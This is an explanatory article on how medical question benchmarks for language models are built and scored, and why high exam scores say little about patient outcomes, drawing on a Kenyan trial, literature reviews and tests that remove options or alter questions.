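# Medical benchmarks for language models and the evidence that patients benefit

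## The steps between a test score and a patient's health

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are programs that produce text in reply to text. Clinicians use them to check diagnoses and to draft notes and summaries of records, and patients describe their symptoms to them. Researchers mostly measure how good a model is at medicine with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. MedQA, an early benchmark still in use, consists of multiple-choice questions like those in the US medical licensing exam.

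*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 set-ups of text-generating models, and the strongest answered 96.86% of 1,273 questions correctly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model's effect on patients instead. The trial randomised 103 Kenyan clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without advice from the model. It enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients in the group with the advice and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

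Some of this contrast comes from comparing different models. The Kenyan tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 88.16% in Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), an independent evaluator's ranking. But a nine-point difference on an exam can hardly explain the whole contrast. For a patient to benefit, the model has to contain the relevant knowledge and give the right answer to the input it receives. The user has to supply the right input, understand the reply and act on it. The patient's care then has to change in a way that improves their health.

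### One headache, followed to the end

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 41-year-old woman who uses a consumer symptom checker to report a headache that started the day before. Several of the paper's authors work at a company, Atman Labs. The woman does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, that it was the worst of her life, or that it came on as she lifted a suitcase. Together those details suggest a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill. The tool does not prompt her for these details. It lists tension headache and migraine as possible causes and recommends routine follow-up. The paper's example ends there, but it can be extended to show how each step could go well or badly.

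Gaps in the model's medical knowledge are the patient's smallest problem. Sivanathan and colleagues report that models of this class diagnosed simulated headache patients with 97.5% accuracy when given a complete history.

A correct exam answer shows less than it seems to, though. An exam question about this woman would list subarachnoid haemorrhage among four options, and the model would only have to pick it, but a conversation offers no such list. In the invented case, the tool names the haemorrhage when prompted, then advises against a lumbar puncture, the test of spinal fluid that could have revealed it. A grader who checked only for the right diagnosis would pass this reply, even though it leaves her at home.

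An exam question already includes the patient's history and the decisive detail, but at home the woman has to volunteer that detail or the model has to ask for it. Across 1,000 simulated headache consultations, researchers cut the history from complete to a fifth of its content, and the share of replies acknowledging that it was too early to decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%. These were simulations, and the paper that reports them argues against letting such tools triage patients alone. A randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, which Sivanathan and colleagues also cite, found a similar problem with real people. Models named the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when researchers gave them the written case, but in fewer than 34.5% when participants described the problem themselves. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now old. The woman also has to understand the reply,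 and she may see three conditions listed, recognise migraine and stop reading.

Even if the tool does ask, and advises her to go to an emergency department at once, she may stay at home if the pain eases by evening. Trained users do not always follow the advice either. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the Kenyan tool had raised its most serious alert and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in the rest.

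If she does go, her care has to differ from what she would have received without the tool. A busy doctor may hear "headache, getting better" and send her home with painkillers. The tool also makes no difference if her sister would have driven her to hospital anyway and the doctor would have ordered the same scan. Agweyu and colleagues suspect something like this happened in Kenya, where the clinic network already ran regular audits and peer review, which left the tool less to improve.

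A correct diagnosis also has to improve the patient's health. If an earlier scan shows that a woman's headache comes from a burst aneurysm, surgeons can seal it before it bleeds again, and the scan may have saved her life. If the first bleed has already done its damage, the diagnosis comes too late to help much. Most people who report a headache don't have a burst aneurysm and get well within days whatever anybody tells them. Alastair Denniston, one of the Kenyan trial's investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that because many illnesses in primary care clear up on their own, even real improvements in clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

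Sometimes every step succeeds. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, credits the same tool with helping her catch a whooshing sound through her stethoscope while examining an infant. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started medication. Njeri believes that on any other day she would have sent the child home. Her belief is the only evidence of what the tool added, and no single case can provide better evidence, because nobody can observe the same visit without the tool.

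The losses along the way multiply. Take some made-up numbers for patients whose diagnosis a clinician is about to miss:

- the model gives the right answer from a complete history in 97% of cases;
- the decisive detail reaches the model in 60% of those;
- the user acts on the advice in 50% of what remains;
- care really changes in 80% of these;
- the change improves the patient's health in 30%.

The product, 0.97 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, is about 0.07, so about seven in a hundred such patients end up better off. A perfect exam score would raise that from 6.98 to 7.2 in a hundred. Getting the decisive detail to the model in 90% of cases instead of 60% would raise it to 10.5. The real percentages are unknown and surely vary between clinics, but the calculation shows why another point on an exam now helps patients so little. It also overestimates the tool's benefit, because it leaves out visits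 in which bad advice turns a right decision into a wrong one.

### Which studies test which step

Exam-style questions test little beyond whether the model has the knowledge, because the question writer supplies both the patient's history and the answer options. Graded free-text tests go a little further, because the model writes its own reply to a question or a vignette (a short written case about an invented or edited patient). Clinicians or a second language model then check the reply against a rubric, a list of criteria with points. The input is still tidy text that someone else wrote. In a user experiment, the model receives the case through a person, and researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not.

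Some studies in working clinics use a process measure, a measure of the care given, such as whether the recorded diagnosis was correct or the note complete. Others use a patient outcome, a measure of what happens to the patient, such as recovery, admission to hospital or death. For the woman with the headache, "scanned within an hour of arrival" is a process measure, and "alive and independent six months later" is a patient outcome. Researchers favour process measures because every visit yields one and it is available the same day.

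A process measure becomes a surrogate when someone uses it in place of a patient outcome because they expect it to predict that outcome. The expectation may be sound, and quick scans for suspected brain bleeds probably do save lives, but it needs its own evidence, as the Kenyan trial shows. Expert reviewers rated the assisted clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better, yet treatment failure did not change significantly. Either these improvements did little for patients, or they did a modest amount of good that a trial of that size could not detect. Agweyu and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

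People who assess medical scanners met the same difficulty decades earlier. A sharper image need not mean a better diagnosis, and a better diagnosis need not mean a healthier patient. Fryback and Thornbury (1991), in *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging*, arranged the evidence for an imaging test as a ladder of six levels:

1. the technical quality of the images;
2. the accuracy of the diagnoses that readers make from them;
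3. whether the result changes what the referring physician thinks;
4. whether it changes the plan for managing the patient;
5. whether patients do better;
6. whether the benefits to society justify the costs.

In their account, success at each lower level is logically necessary for success at higher levels but never sufficient. Most of the levels also apply to language models.

| Step | Study that tests it | Nearest level of the 1991 ladder |
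|---|---|---|
| The model contains the knowledge | Exam-style questions | 2, accuracy |
| It gives the right answer to the input it receives | Free text graded against a rubric | 2, accuracy |
| The user supplies the right input and understands the reply | User experiments | 3, the physician's thinking (covers the understanding only) |
| The user acts on the reply | User experiments; process measures in clinics | 4, the management plan |
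| The care changes | Process measures in clinics | 4, the management plan |
| The patient does better | Trials that count patient outcomes | 5, patient outcomes |

The ladder fits language models imperfectly in places. Radiographers take a scan by protocol, so the accuracy of its reading is a fairly stable property of the test. A language model's accuracy depends on what the user types, and the ladder has no level for that. It is also less certain here that a gain at one level requires a gain at the level below. An alert that is wrong in its details can still prompt a clinician to listen to a patient's chest again, and the patient can benefit. Spending can also change without a change in health. Agweyu and colleagues found slightly lower spending on antibiotics among the assisted clinicians, which is a gain at the sixth level (cost) without a demonstrated gain at the fifth (patient health).

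Measuring outcomes closer to a patient's health costs more, and it also makes the model's effect harder to isolate. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) separates tests of what a model can do from tests of its use in the clinic, and describes a tension in choosing what a trial should measure. Some measures respond clearly to the model, while others, such as mortality, are more clinically meaningful but depend on many other things. An exam score is at one extreme, because only the model answered the questions, and death within a month is at the other.

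### Where the published studies lie

Most studies have tested language models without using data from real patients. In *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 (37%) used exam-style tasks and 1,857 (40%) used simulated scenarios. The other 1,048 (23%) used real patient data, and 19 of those, or 0.4% of the total, were prospective randomised trials. Even a study that uses real patient data may not affect anyone's care, for example if it runs a model on old discharge letters.

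At least a quarter of the studies were also small, with samples under 30. Chen and colleagues collected 1,046 comparisons between models and people. The models did better in 33% of them, and the results depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. A headline that a model "beats doctors" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which doctors it was compared with and on what task.

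Chen and colleagues used a language model to help with their review because 4,609 papers are more than a team can comfortably sort by hand. Occasional errors hardly matter for the large categories, but they might for the smallest, trials. If the model had put just 1% of the studies in the wrong category, that would be 46 papers, more than twice the 19 trials counted. Even if all 46 were overlooked trials, trials would make up only 1.4% of the literature, so the finding that they are rare is safe, though the exact count is less certain. Sivanathan and colleagues report that an earlier review of 519 studies, up to early 2024, found real patient care data in only 5%. The rise from 5% to 23% may partly reflect progress and partly different sorting rules.

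The count is also a year old, so it doesn't include the Kenyan trial, which came out in the summer of 2026. Even some researchers who run exam comparisons want more such trials. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ranked GPT-5 first among five systems on a sample of MedQA questions, and said that trials with patient-centred endpoints were perhaps the most important thing still missing.

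Trials are slow, however, compared with the pace of model releases. According to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026), the models in randomised trials had a median age of 21 months, and 62% of the trials evaluated a system whose developer had stopped releasing new versions, compared with 16% of preprints. Only half of the trials reported which version of the model they used, so for the other half readers cannot look up the exam score of the model that patients received.

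## Exam-style questions: how they are built, scored and read

An exam score is often the first evidence a reader meets about a medical model. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) lists MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and MMLU (a general knowledge test with some medical parts) among the usual question sets. Each set gives a single percentage, but the percentages aren't interchangeable because the questions test quite different things.

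### What the questions ask

Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, built MedQA from licensing exams and practice tests that anyone could read online. The set includes Chinese-language questions, but a "MedQA score" normally refers to the 12,723 English questions in the style of the US exam. A random 1,273 of these form the test set. To stay within fair-use rules, the team deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four.

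Nearly all the English questions describe a patient (98 of the 100 that the authors checked). Many need two steps: work out the disease, then answer something about it. An invented example:

> A 29-year-old woman has had palpitations, tremor and weight loss for two months. She is eight weeks pregnant. Her pulse is 112 per minute, her eyes protrude slightly and her thyroid gland is evenly enlarged. Blood tests show a high level of thyroid hormone and almost no thyroid-stimulating hormone. Which of the following is the most appropriate treatment?
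>
> (A) Radioactive iodine (B) Methimazole (C) Propylthiouracil (D) Levothyroxine

The blood tests show an overactive thyroid, and the eyes and the even swelling point to Graves' disease, in which the immune system overstimulates the gland. Levothyroxine is thyroid hormone, so it would make her worse. Radioactive iodine destroys the gland, but it crosses the placenta and can also destroy the baby's thyroid. Methimazole is the usual drug for adults, and a model that overlooks the pregnancy will choose it. Doctors generally prefer propylthiouracil in early pregnancy because methimazole carries a higher risk of birth defects, so the answer is C.

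A correct answer shows that the model can link findings to a disease, recall the treatments and notice the one detail that changes the choice. As with the headache, it doesn't show that the model would have asked for that detail. Someone who knew only that A and D are dangerous here would still have a 50% chance of answering correctly.

Guessing raises scores on multiple-choice questions. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4 on average. The best system that Jin, Pan and colleagues tested in 2020 scored 36.7%, which by this formula means it knew about 16% of the answers.

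*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger than MedQA, with 193,155 questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests. Its questions are also much shorter, averaging about 13 tokens (words or pieces of words) against about 117 in MedQA. They seldom have room for a patient's history, so a correct answer mostly shows that the model remembers a fact. The best model in 2022 answered 47% correctly, while top candidates in these exams averaged about 90%.

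MedMCQA scores are rarely published with the test's subject mix or a note that its test and development questions come from different exams. Dentistry supplies 1,203 of the 6,150 test questions, more than surgery, general medicine and paediatrics together, according to the subject counts in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026). The development set has 4,183 questions, from an exam that Pal and colleagues thought was easier. Warner and colleagues score models on 4,180 questions, which looks like the development set, so two published MedMCQA scores may come from different exams.

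*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests how well a model reads research results. Its questions come from papers whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The model receives the paper's abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. In the statin paper, 16% of treated patients developed atrial fibrillation, compared with 33% of the others, so the answer is yes. A correct answer shows that the model's reading of the results matches the paper's conclusion, which may itself be wrong. Always answering "yes" scores 55.2% on the 500 test questions, and one human annotator scored 78.0%.

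*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi and colleagues, 2022) selected six as medical: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. Together they have 1,089 test questions, but medical genetics has only 100, so each question in that subject is worth one percentage point. The professional medicine questions come from the US licensing exam, on which test-takers at the 95th percentile score about 87%. Other questions are less related to clinical practice, such as a college medicine question about the main factors that determine success in sport.

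Singhal and colleagues at Google combined these four sets with three collections of questions from the public to form MultiMedQA. The public's questions (104 in LiveQA, 674 in MedicationQA and 3,375 in HealthSearchQA) call for written answers, which people had to judge. Anyone who quotes a MultiMedQA result should say which of the seven parts it covers.

| Set | Source | Test questions | Answer format | A correct answer shows |
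|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | US licensing exams and practice tests | 1,273 | One of four | Applying knowledge to a fully described patient |
| MedMCQA | Indian postgraduate entrance exams | 6,150 | One of four | Mostly recall of single facts |
| PubMedQA | Research abstracts | 500 | Yes, no or maybe | Reading results as the paper's authors did |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | Exams and practice questions | 1,089 | One of four | Textbook knowledge, some of it basic biology |

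### What moves a score

The score is the share of questions on which the model's choice matches the key. A program has to find that choice in the reply, and it can miss a correct answer. Warner and colleagues saw models lose marks for correct answers in an unexpected format, and even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when they had asked for a concise answer. On the MedQA ranking of Vals AI, Command R+ scores 2.65%, about a tenth of what blind guessing would score. Vals AI explains that this model sometimes left out the letter of its answer. Llama 4 Maverick scores 43.30% there and 83.82% in the October 2026 run by Freyer and colleagues, a gap of 40 points that can hardly reflect medical knowledge.

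Scores also depend on how failed replies are handled. Freyer and colleagues retried a question up to ten times when a model returned no usable answer, but did not retry wrong answers. With these retries, GLM-5's score rose from 89.71% to 94.97%.

The wording of the prompt can also move a score by several points. Singhal and colleagues had clinicians help write worked examples to put before each question, some with step-by-step reasoning for the model to imitate. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) tested Codex, an older OpenAI model, with different numbers of examples. Its college medicine score rose from 65.3% with no examples to 71.7% with one and 72.3% with five. Its anatomy score fell from 62.2% with no examples to 59.3% with one, then rose to 65.9% with five, though some of that movement may be noise because there were only 135 anatomy questions.

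Another method is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. If a model choosing between two options picks the right one 60% of the time, the majority of five independent attempts will be right 68% of the time. If it picks the right one 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 32% of the time. Voting therefore strengthens the model's existing tendency, right or wrong, without adding knowledge. It raises the total score because models tend to favor the right answer on most questions.

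Newer models can reason at length before they answer, and this has a large effect on their scores. In the run by Freyer and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 scored 85.00% without reasoning and 94.50% with it, a difference of 121 questions. The median reply took 44 seconds instead of under 2, and the cost rose about fiftyfold. Raising the reasoning effort from low to a higher setting changed the scores of three other models by only +1.02, −0.94 and +1.34 points, none of them statistically significant.

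Retrieval lets a model look things up. Jin, Pan and colleagues gave their 2020 systems 18 medical textbooks, and two doctors judged that the books held enough to answer 88 of 100 sampled questions. But for 68 of 100 questions, the 25 paragraphs returned by the search step contained no useful evidence. Retrieval can also change what a question set measures. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) uses a version of PubMedQA without the abstract, so the system must find the evidence itself. If it finds the original paper with its conclusion, the task becomes easier than the one Jin, Dhingra and colleagues designed.

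Developers can also train on such questions. MedQA includes 10,178 training questions and MedMCQA includes 182,822, and *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that learn by trial and error on multiple-choice medical questions. This is legitimate as long as the test questions stay out of the training data, which is hard to guarantee for questions that have been online for years. A published score depends on the prompt, settings, library and marking program as well as the model.

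### From 37% to 97% in six years

The record had risen from 36.7% in 2020 to about 50% when Singhal and colleagues tested Flan-PaLM, a general Google model, in 2022. With worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and majority voting, it scored 67.6%. People often wrongly credit this score to Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM that the team adapted in the same paper to write better answers to the public's questions. Despite Flan-PaLM's record exam score, clinicians judged that only 61.9% of its long answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.6% of Med-PaLM's answers and 92.9% of those written by clinicians.

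Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, was also a specialised model, with training data that medical experts had written or checked. General models soon made much of this specialised training unnecessary for exams. On the Vals AI ranking, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scores 58.47%, and GPT-4 Turbo scores 81.99%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model from September 2024, scores 93.01%, and the full o1 scores 96.52%.

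In April 2026 Vals AI announced that it would no longer run MedQA on new models because scores had saturated. Its final top three were o1 at 96.52%, GPT-5.1 at 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 96.37%, so no newer model had overtaken o1 in more than a year. Vals AI said that almost all recent models exceed 95%, which is a little generous, since its own list has GPT-5.2 at 94.13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 92.06%. The 96.86% that Freyer and colleagues measured in October 2026 came from GPT-6.1 Sol at its low reasoning setting. That is only about a third of a point above o1's score after nearly two years, and the two scores come from different selections of questions.

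### Harder replacements

One response is to write harder questions. MedXpertQA covers 17 specialties at expert level, and its 2,460 text questions have about ten options each, so guessing scores about 10%. Warner and colleagues tested 61 models and found an average score of about 24% on MedXpertQA, against 78% on MedQA. Adjusted for guessing, 24% means knowing about 15% of the answers, close to the best system's adjusted result on MedQA in 2020. Many of the 61 models were small, so the average understates what the strongest can do, but the larger open models still averaged about 29%.

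The other response is to test more things at once. MedMarks, a suite built by Warner and colleagues, combines 30 public benchmarks. A program can check the answers in 19 of them, which include exam questions and medical calculations, while other language models grade free-text answers in the rest. Some of the benchmarks are very small. M-ARC, which tests resistance to inflexible reasoning, has 100 questions, so a score near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

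MedMarks ranks models by win rate. On each benchmark, a model's win rate is the share of the other models that it beats, with a tie counting as half a win. The suite averages these rates, giving somewhat more weight to larger benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tests with 0.663, which means that it won about two-thirds of its pairings, not that it answered two-thirds of the questions correctly. Adding weak models to the field would raise that figure. GPT-5.1 followed with 0.640 and Grok 4 with 0.634. On the free-text tests, GPT-5.2 led with 0.639, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview came eighth of twelve. Developers have released stronger models since these results appeared in May 2026, so the order matters less than how much it changed between the two kinds of test.

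### How small a difference can mean something

First and second place on the Vals AI list are 0.14 percentage points apart. That is about two questions on the official 1,273-question test set, or about three on the 2,000 randomly chosen MedQA questions that Vals AI describes as its base.

A test set is a sample of the possible questions, so the score has a sampling error. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that the data are reasonably compatible with, extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. Vishwanath and colleagues, in their comparison of general models with specialised clinical tools, report a score of 97.4% on 500 questions. The standard error is √(0.974 × 0.026/500), or 0.71 points, so the interval is about plus or minus 1.4 points. This formula is slightly off near 100%,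 because there is less room above the score than below it. The more accurate Wilson interval is 95.6% to 98.5%.

Freyer and colleagues report Wilson intervals for every model. The top model answered 1,233 questions correctly, with an interval of 95.75% to 97.68%. The runner-up, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered one fewer correctly and has practically the same interval, so the data don't show which of the two is better.

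Overlapping intervals are a crude test, however, because both models answered the same questions. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose there are 40 such questions in a hypothetical comparison. If the models were equally good, each would win about 20, and the split would have to be at least 27 to 13 to be significant on an exact test, a gap of 14 questions, or 1.1 points. Freyer and colleagues ran such tests on two systems scoring around 89%, GPT-6 Luna Decisions and JEV. Luna Decisions alone was right on 70 questions and JEV alone on 60, a difference of 0.79 points that chance could easily produce.

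### Why nobody should expect 100%

Some benchmark questions have a wrong answer marked as correct. If 2% did, a doctor who answered every question correctly would score 98%.

It is hard to establish how many answer keys are wrong. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues made a rough estimate for PubMedQA, where two annotators labelled each question, one with the paper's conclusion in view and one without, and discussed any disagreement. A wrong label could slip through if both made the same mistake. They erred on 9.6% and 22% of the test questions respectively, and half the product of these rates is about 1%. The researchers say the error rate could be as low as that, so the figure is optimistic, and it depends on two people having checked each answer. MedQA's keys come from exams and practice tests, with no guarantee of the same checking. Keys can also go out of date as medicine changes, and MedMCQA's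 test questions go back to 1991.

Even a small share of wrong answer keys would make comparisons between the top models unreliable. The best model in the October 2026 run missed 40 of 1,273 questions. If 2% of the keys were wrong, about 25 questions would be affected, and if the model had answered all of those correctly, it would have made only 15 real mistakes. A model with a better score might match more of the wrong keys because it learned the same misconception or saw the keys in training. Missing images seem to matter less. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 questions that may refer to an image the models never received, and excluding them raised the top score only from 96.86% to 96.91%.

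### What a high score is good for

Answering 1,233 of 1,273 varied licensing questions correctly takes more than good knowledge of a few specialties. Even allowing for some leaked questions, a score in the nineties is good evidence that a model has broad recall and can apply it to a tidy case. It is a poor guide for comparing two models that both score in the nineties.

An exam-style test works better as a filter, and it is very cheap. At the prices Freyer and colleagues paid, the whole MedQA test cost about $1.10 with their most accurate model and about 10 cents with GPT-6 Luna at its low setting, which scored 94.19%. The weakest system, Kev 4B, scored 67.71%, getting 411 questions wrong even though the right answer was always among the options. A hospital has little reason to have clinicians test such a model further, provided that somebody has first read a sample of its raw replies to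 check that the marking program interpreted them correctly.

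## Checking whether an exam score reflects medical competence

A model can earn the same mark by working through the case, by finding the other options implausible, or by having seen the question during training. To tell these apart, researchers change one feature of the test and see what happens to the score. The checks below start with the easiest to run. A fall in the score needs as much scrutiny as a high score, because changing a question often makes it harder for everyone, including doctors.

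### Withholding the answer choices

The simplest change is to delete the options and ask for the answer in words. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) did this in *From Small to Large* with twelve models and 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set of cases for US board preparation. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, marked the written answers against the key. The average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The paper's summary mentions fourteen models and 3,076 questions, but this fall excludes two models added for a side comparison and 500 questions from PubMedQA, where the answer is always yes, no or maybe.

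| Model | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| Average of all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

Removing the answer options can change which model scores higher. MedGemma 27B, which Google adapted to medicine, beat Mistral Large 3 by about a point with the options and trailed it by almost nine without them. The options also make small models look closer to large ones than they are. On average, each developer's larger model led its smaller one by 10.1 points with the options and 13.4 without them.

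Blind guessing explains part of the fall. A model that can answer 50.9% of the questions unaided and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 63%, which leaves 19 points of the fall unexplained. Some of those points probably come from partial knowledge, where the model can't produce the answer unaided but can pick it out from the options or rule out the others. That ability is little help outside an exam.

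A good objection to all this is that some questions make no sense without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for the true statement about a particular milk tooth, but many statements about it are true. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept such questions in. Scores fell by 35.6 points on MedMCQA and 28.7 on MedQA, as one would expect if short factual questions depend more on their options. Even a question that makes sense without its options can become less precise. For the pregnant woman with Graves' disease, a model might answer "an antithyroid drug", which is true but too vague to match the key.

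Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, took more care over this, asking open-ended versions only of questions that seemed answerable from their text alone. The best of their 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 63.1%. Some flawed questions still got through the filter. Six medical experts checked a sample of 1,200 answers and discarded 167 because the question was unclear, poor or outdated.

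The marking adds some error, though probably not much in the first study, where an independent reviewer, a veterinarian, agreed with Claude on 49 of 50 verdicts. On the Polish exams, the model grader accepted 270 of 743 answers, while the experts accepted 220.

The twelve models may also have reasoned less in the open-ended test, which alone would have lowered their scores. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility. Reasoning raised Kimi K2.5's MedQA score by 9.5 points. The twelve models used about 2,200 tokens per question with the answer options and about 700 without, but these counts include the prompts, so they don't show how long the models reasoned.

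People would also score lower without answer options. The paper's 87% expert score on MedQA comes from people who saw the options, and Nananukul and Kejriwal did not test anyone without them. Their result therefore can't show that models rely on the options more than doctors do. Anyone who repeats the check should first remove the questions that can't be answered without their options, and should have a few doctors answer the same open-ended questions.

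### Looking for signs that the model has seen the questions

Developers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer contamination (the presence of test questions, or close copies, in that data) from how a model behaves.

Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to write the question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the result matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus reproduced 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, 9.3%.

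That quarter may overstate memorization, because the answer options reveal a lot about a question. A medical student shown radioactive iodine, methimazole, propylthiouracil and levothyroxine might well guess a question about treating an overactive thyroid in pregnancy without having seen it. Two runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examined 120 of the successful reconstructions and rated 107 as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither run found one that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. However, the models that wrote the reconstructions had been told not to invent patient details, so the lack of such details is weak evidence against memorization.

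If the scores came mostly from memory, accuracy should be far lower on questions a model couldn't rebuild than on those it could. Accuracy averaged 81.0% on the questions models couldn't rebuild and 88.4% on those they could. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 88.0% and 94.0% respectively, and 89.6% overall. Even if its whole advantage on rebuilt questions came from memory, that would have added only 1.6 points to its overall score. The true contribution could be smaller, since easy questions are easier both to answer and to rebuild.

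This calculation assumes that the model hadn't seen the questions it failed to rebuild, and that may be wrong. A model could learn the answer to a question without being able to reconstruct the question from its options. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore ran a different test, giving models the first half of 180 questions and asking them to finish each one word for word. Of 2,160 attempts, 10 came close to the original wording when the prompt named the dataset, and 4 did when it didn't. Verbatim memory seems to be rare, but a model trained on paraphrases or forum discussions of the questions would have an unfair advantage that this test wouldn't detect.

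Wrong answer keys also help show whether models memorised the answers, because a model that had memorised the key would repeat its mistakes. All twelve models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight models agreed on the same other answer. An audit by Claude Opus 5.5 judged 65 of the 107 keys wrong, outdated or ambiguous, and none of the models was reproducing a memorised key on those questions. This evidence is limited because nobody counted how often the models matched a faulty key elsewhere.

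### Altering the questions

Another way to test for shortcuts is to keep the medical content and change the structure of the question. Lasik and colleagues did this with Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff, some of which also exist in English. Three kinds of alteration make up their main result:

- Some exam questions list numbered statements and offer combinations as options, such as "1 and 3". The altered version drops the combinations and asks for the exact set of true statements.
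- Some have an option such as "answers C and D are correct". The altered version drops it and asks for every correct option.
- In ordinary questions, "None of the answers is correct" replaces the right option.

The score of Qwen3.5-122B, again the best model, fell by 28.4 points on the English exams and by 31 on the Polish ones. Its average score over all the exams fell from 77% to 47%.

Much of this drop occurs because each mark now requires more knowledge, not because the model knows less. The original version of a question with five statements offers five combinations, and a model that is sure about one or two statements can often find the right one. The altered version has 31 possible answers and gives no partial credit. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time will get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

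The "none" alteration has the opposite weakness, because the right answer to every altered question is "none" and a model that always chose it would score 100%. MediPhi, a small medical model, gained 3.8 points on the altered Polish exams, and Lasik and colleagues attributed the gain to its tendency to choose that option. A fair version would include questions where "none" is wrong.

Bedi and colleagues used the same idea in a 2025 paper in JAMA Network Open, replacing the right option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". The substitution doesn't always leave one clearly correct answer. If it removes propylthiouracil from the thyroid question, a doctor could defend choosing methimazole, since leaving the disease untreated is dangerous too. A clinician screened the altered questions for such problems and kept 68 of 100. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1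 and 16 for o3-mini, both reasoning models, and by up to 38 for the others. With 68 questions each figure is rough, but the gap between the reasoning models and the worst performers is too large to be explained by the small sample. Models have improved a lot since then, and Lasik and colleagues tested no flagship commercial models, so neither study shows how much accuracy today's strongest models would lose.

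Contamination doesn't seem to explain the falls in scores on the Polish exams. Lasik and colleagues estimated how familiar six models were with exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026, and the estimates were no lower for 2026 than for the older exams. Llama 3.3's estimates were 13.5–18% for the 2026 exams, which did not exist when Meta released the model, so estimates of that size are probably background noise.

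For *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, altered questions that come with a picture, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash. The questions came from the image challenges of two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). They tested six models, and the results for GPT-5 show the pattern.

| Change | Questions | Before | After |
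|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, NEJM questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, no image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Options reordered, image present | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| All wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones, image present | 175 | 66.3% | 90.9% |
| Image swapped for one that fits a wrong option | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

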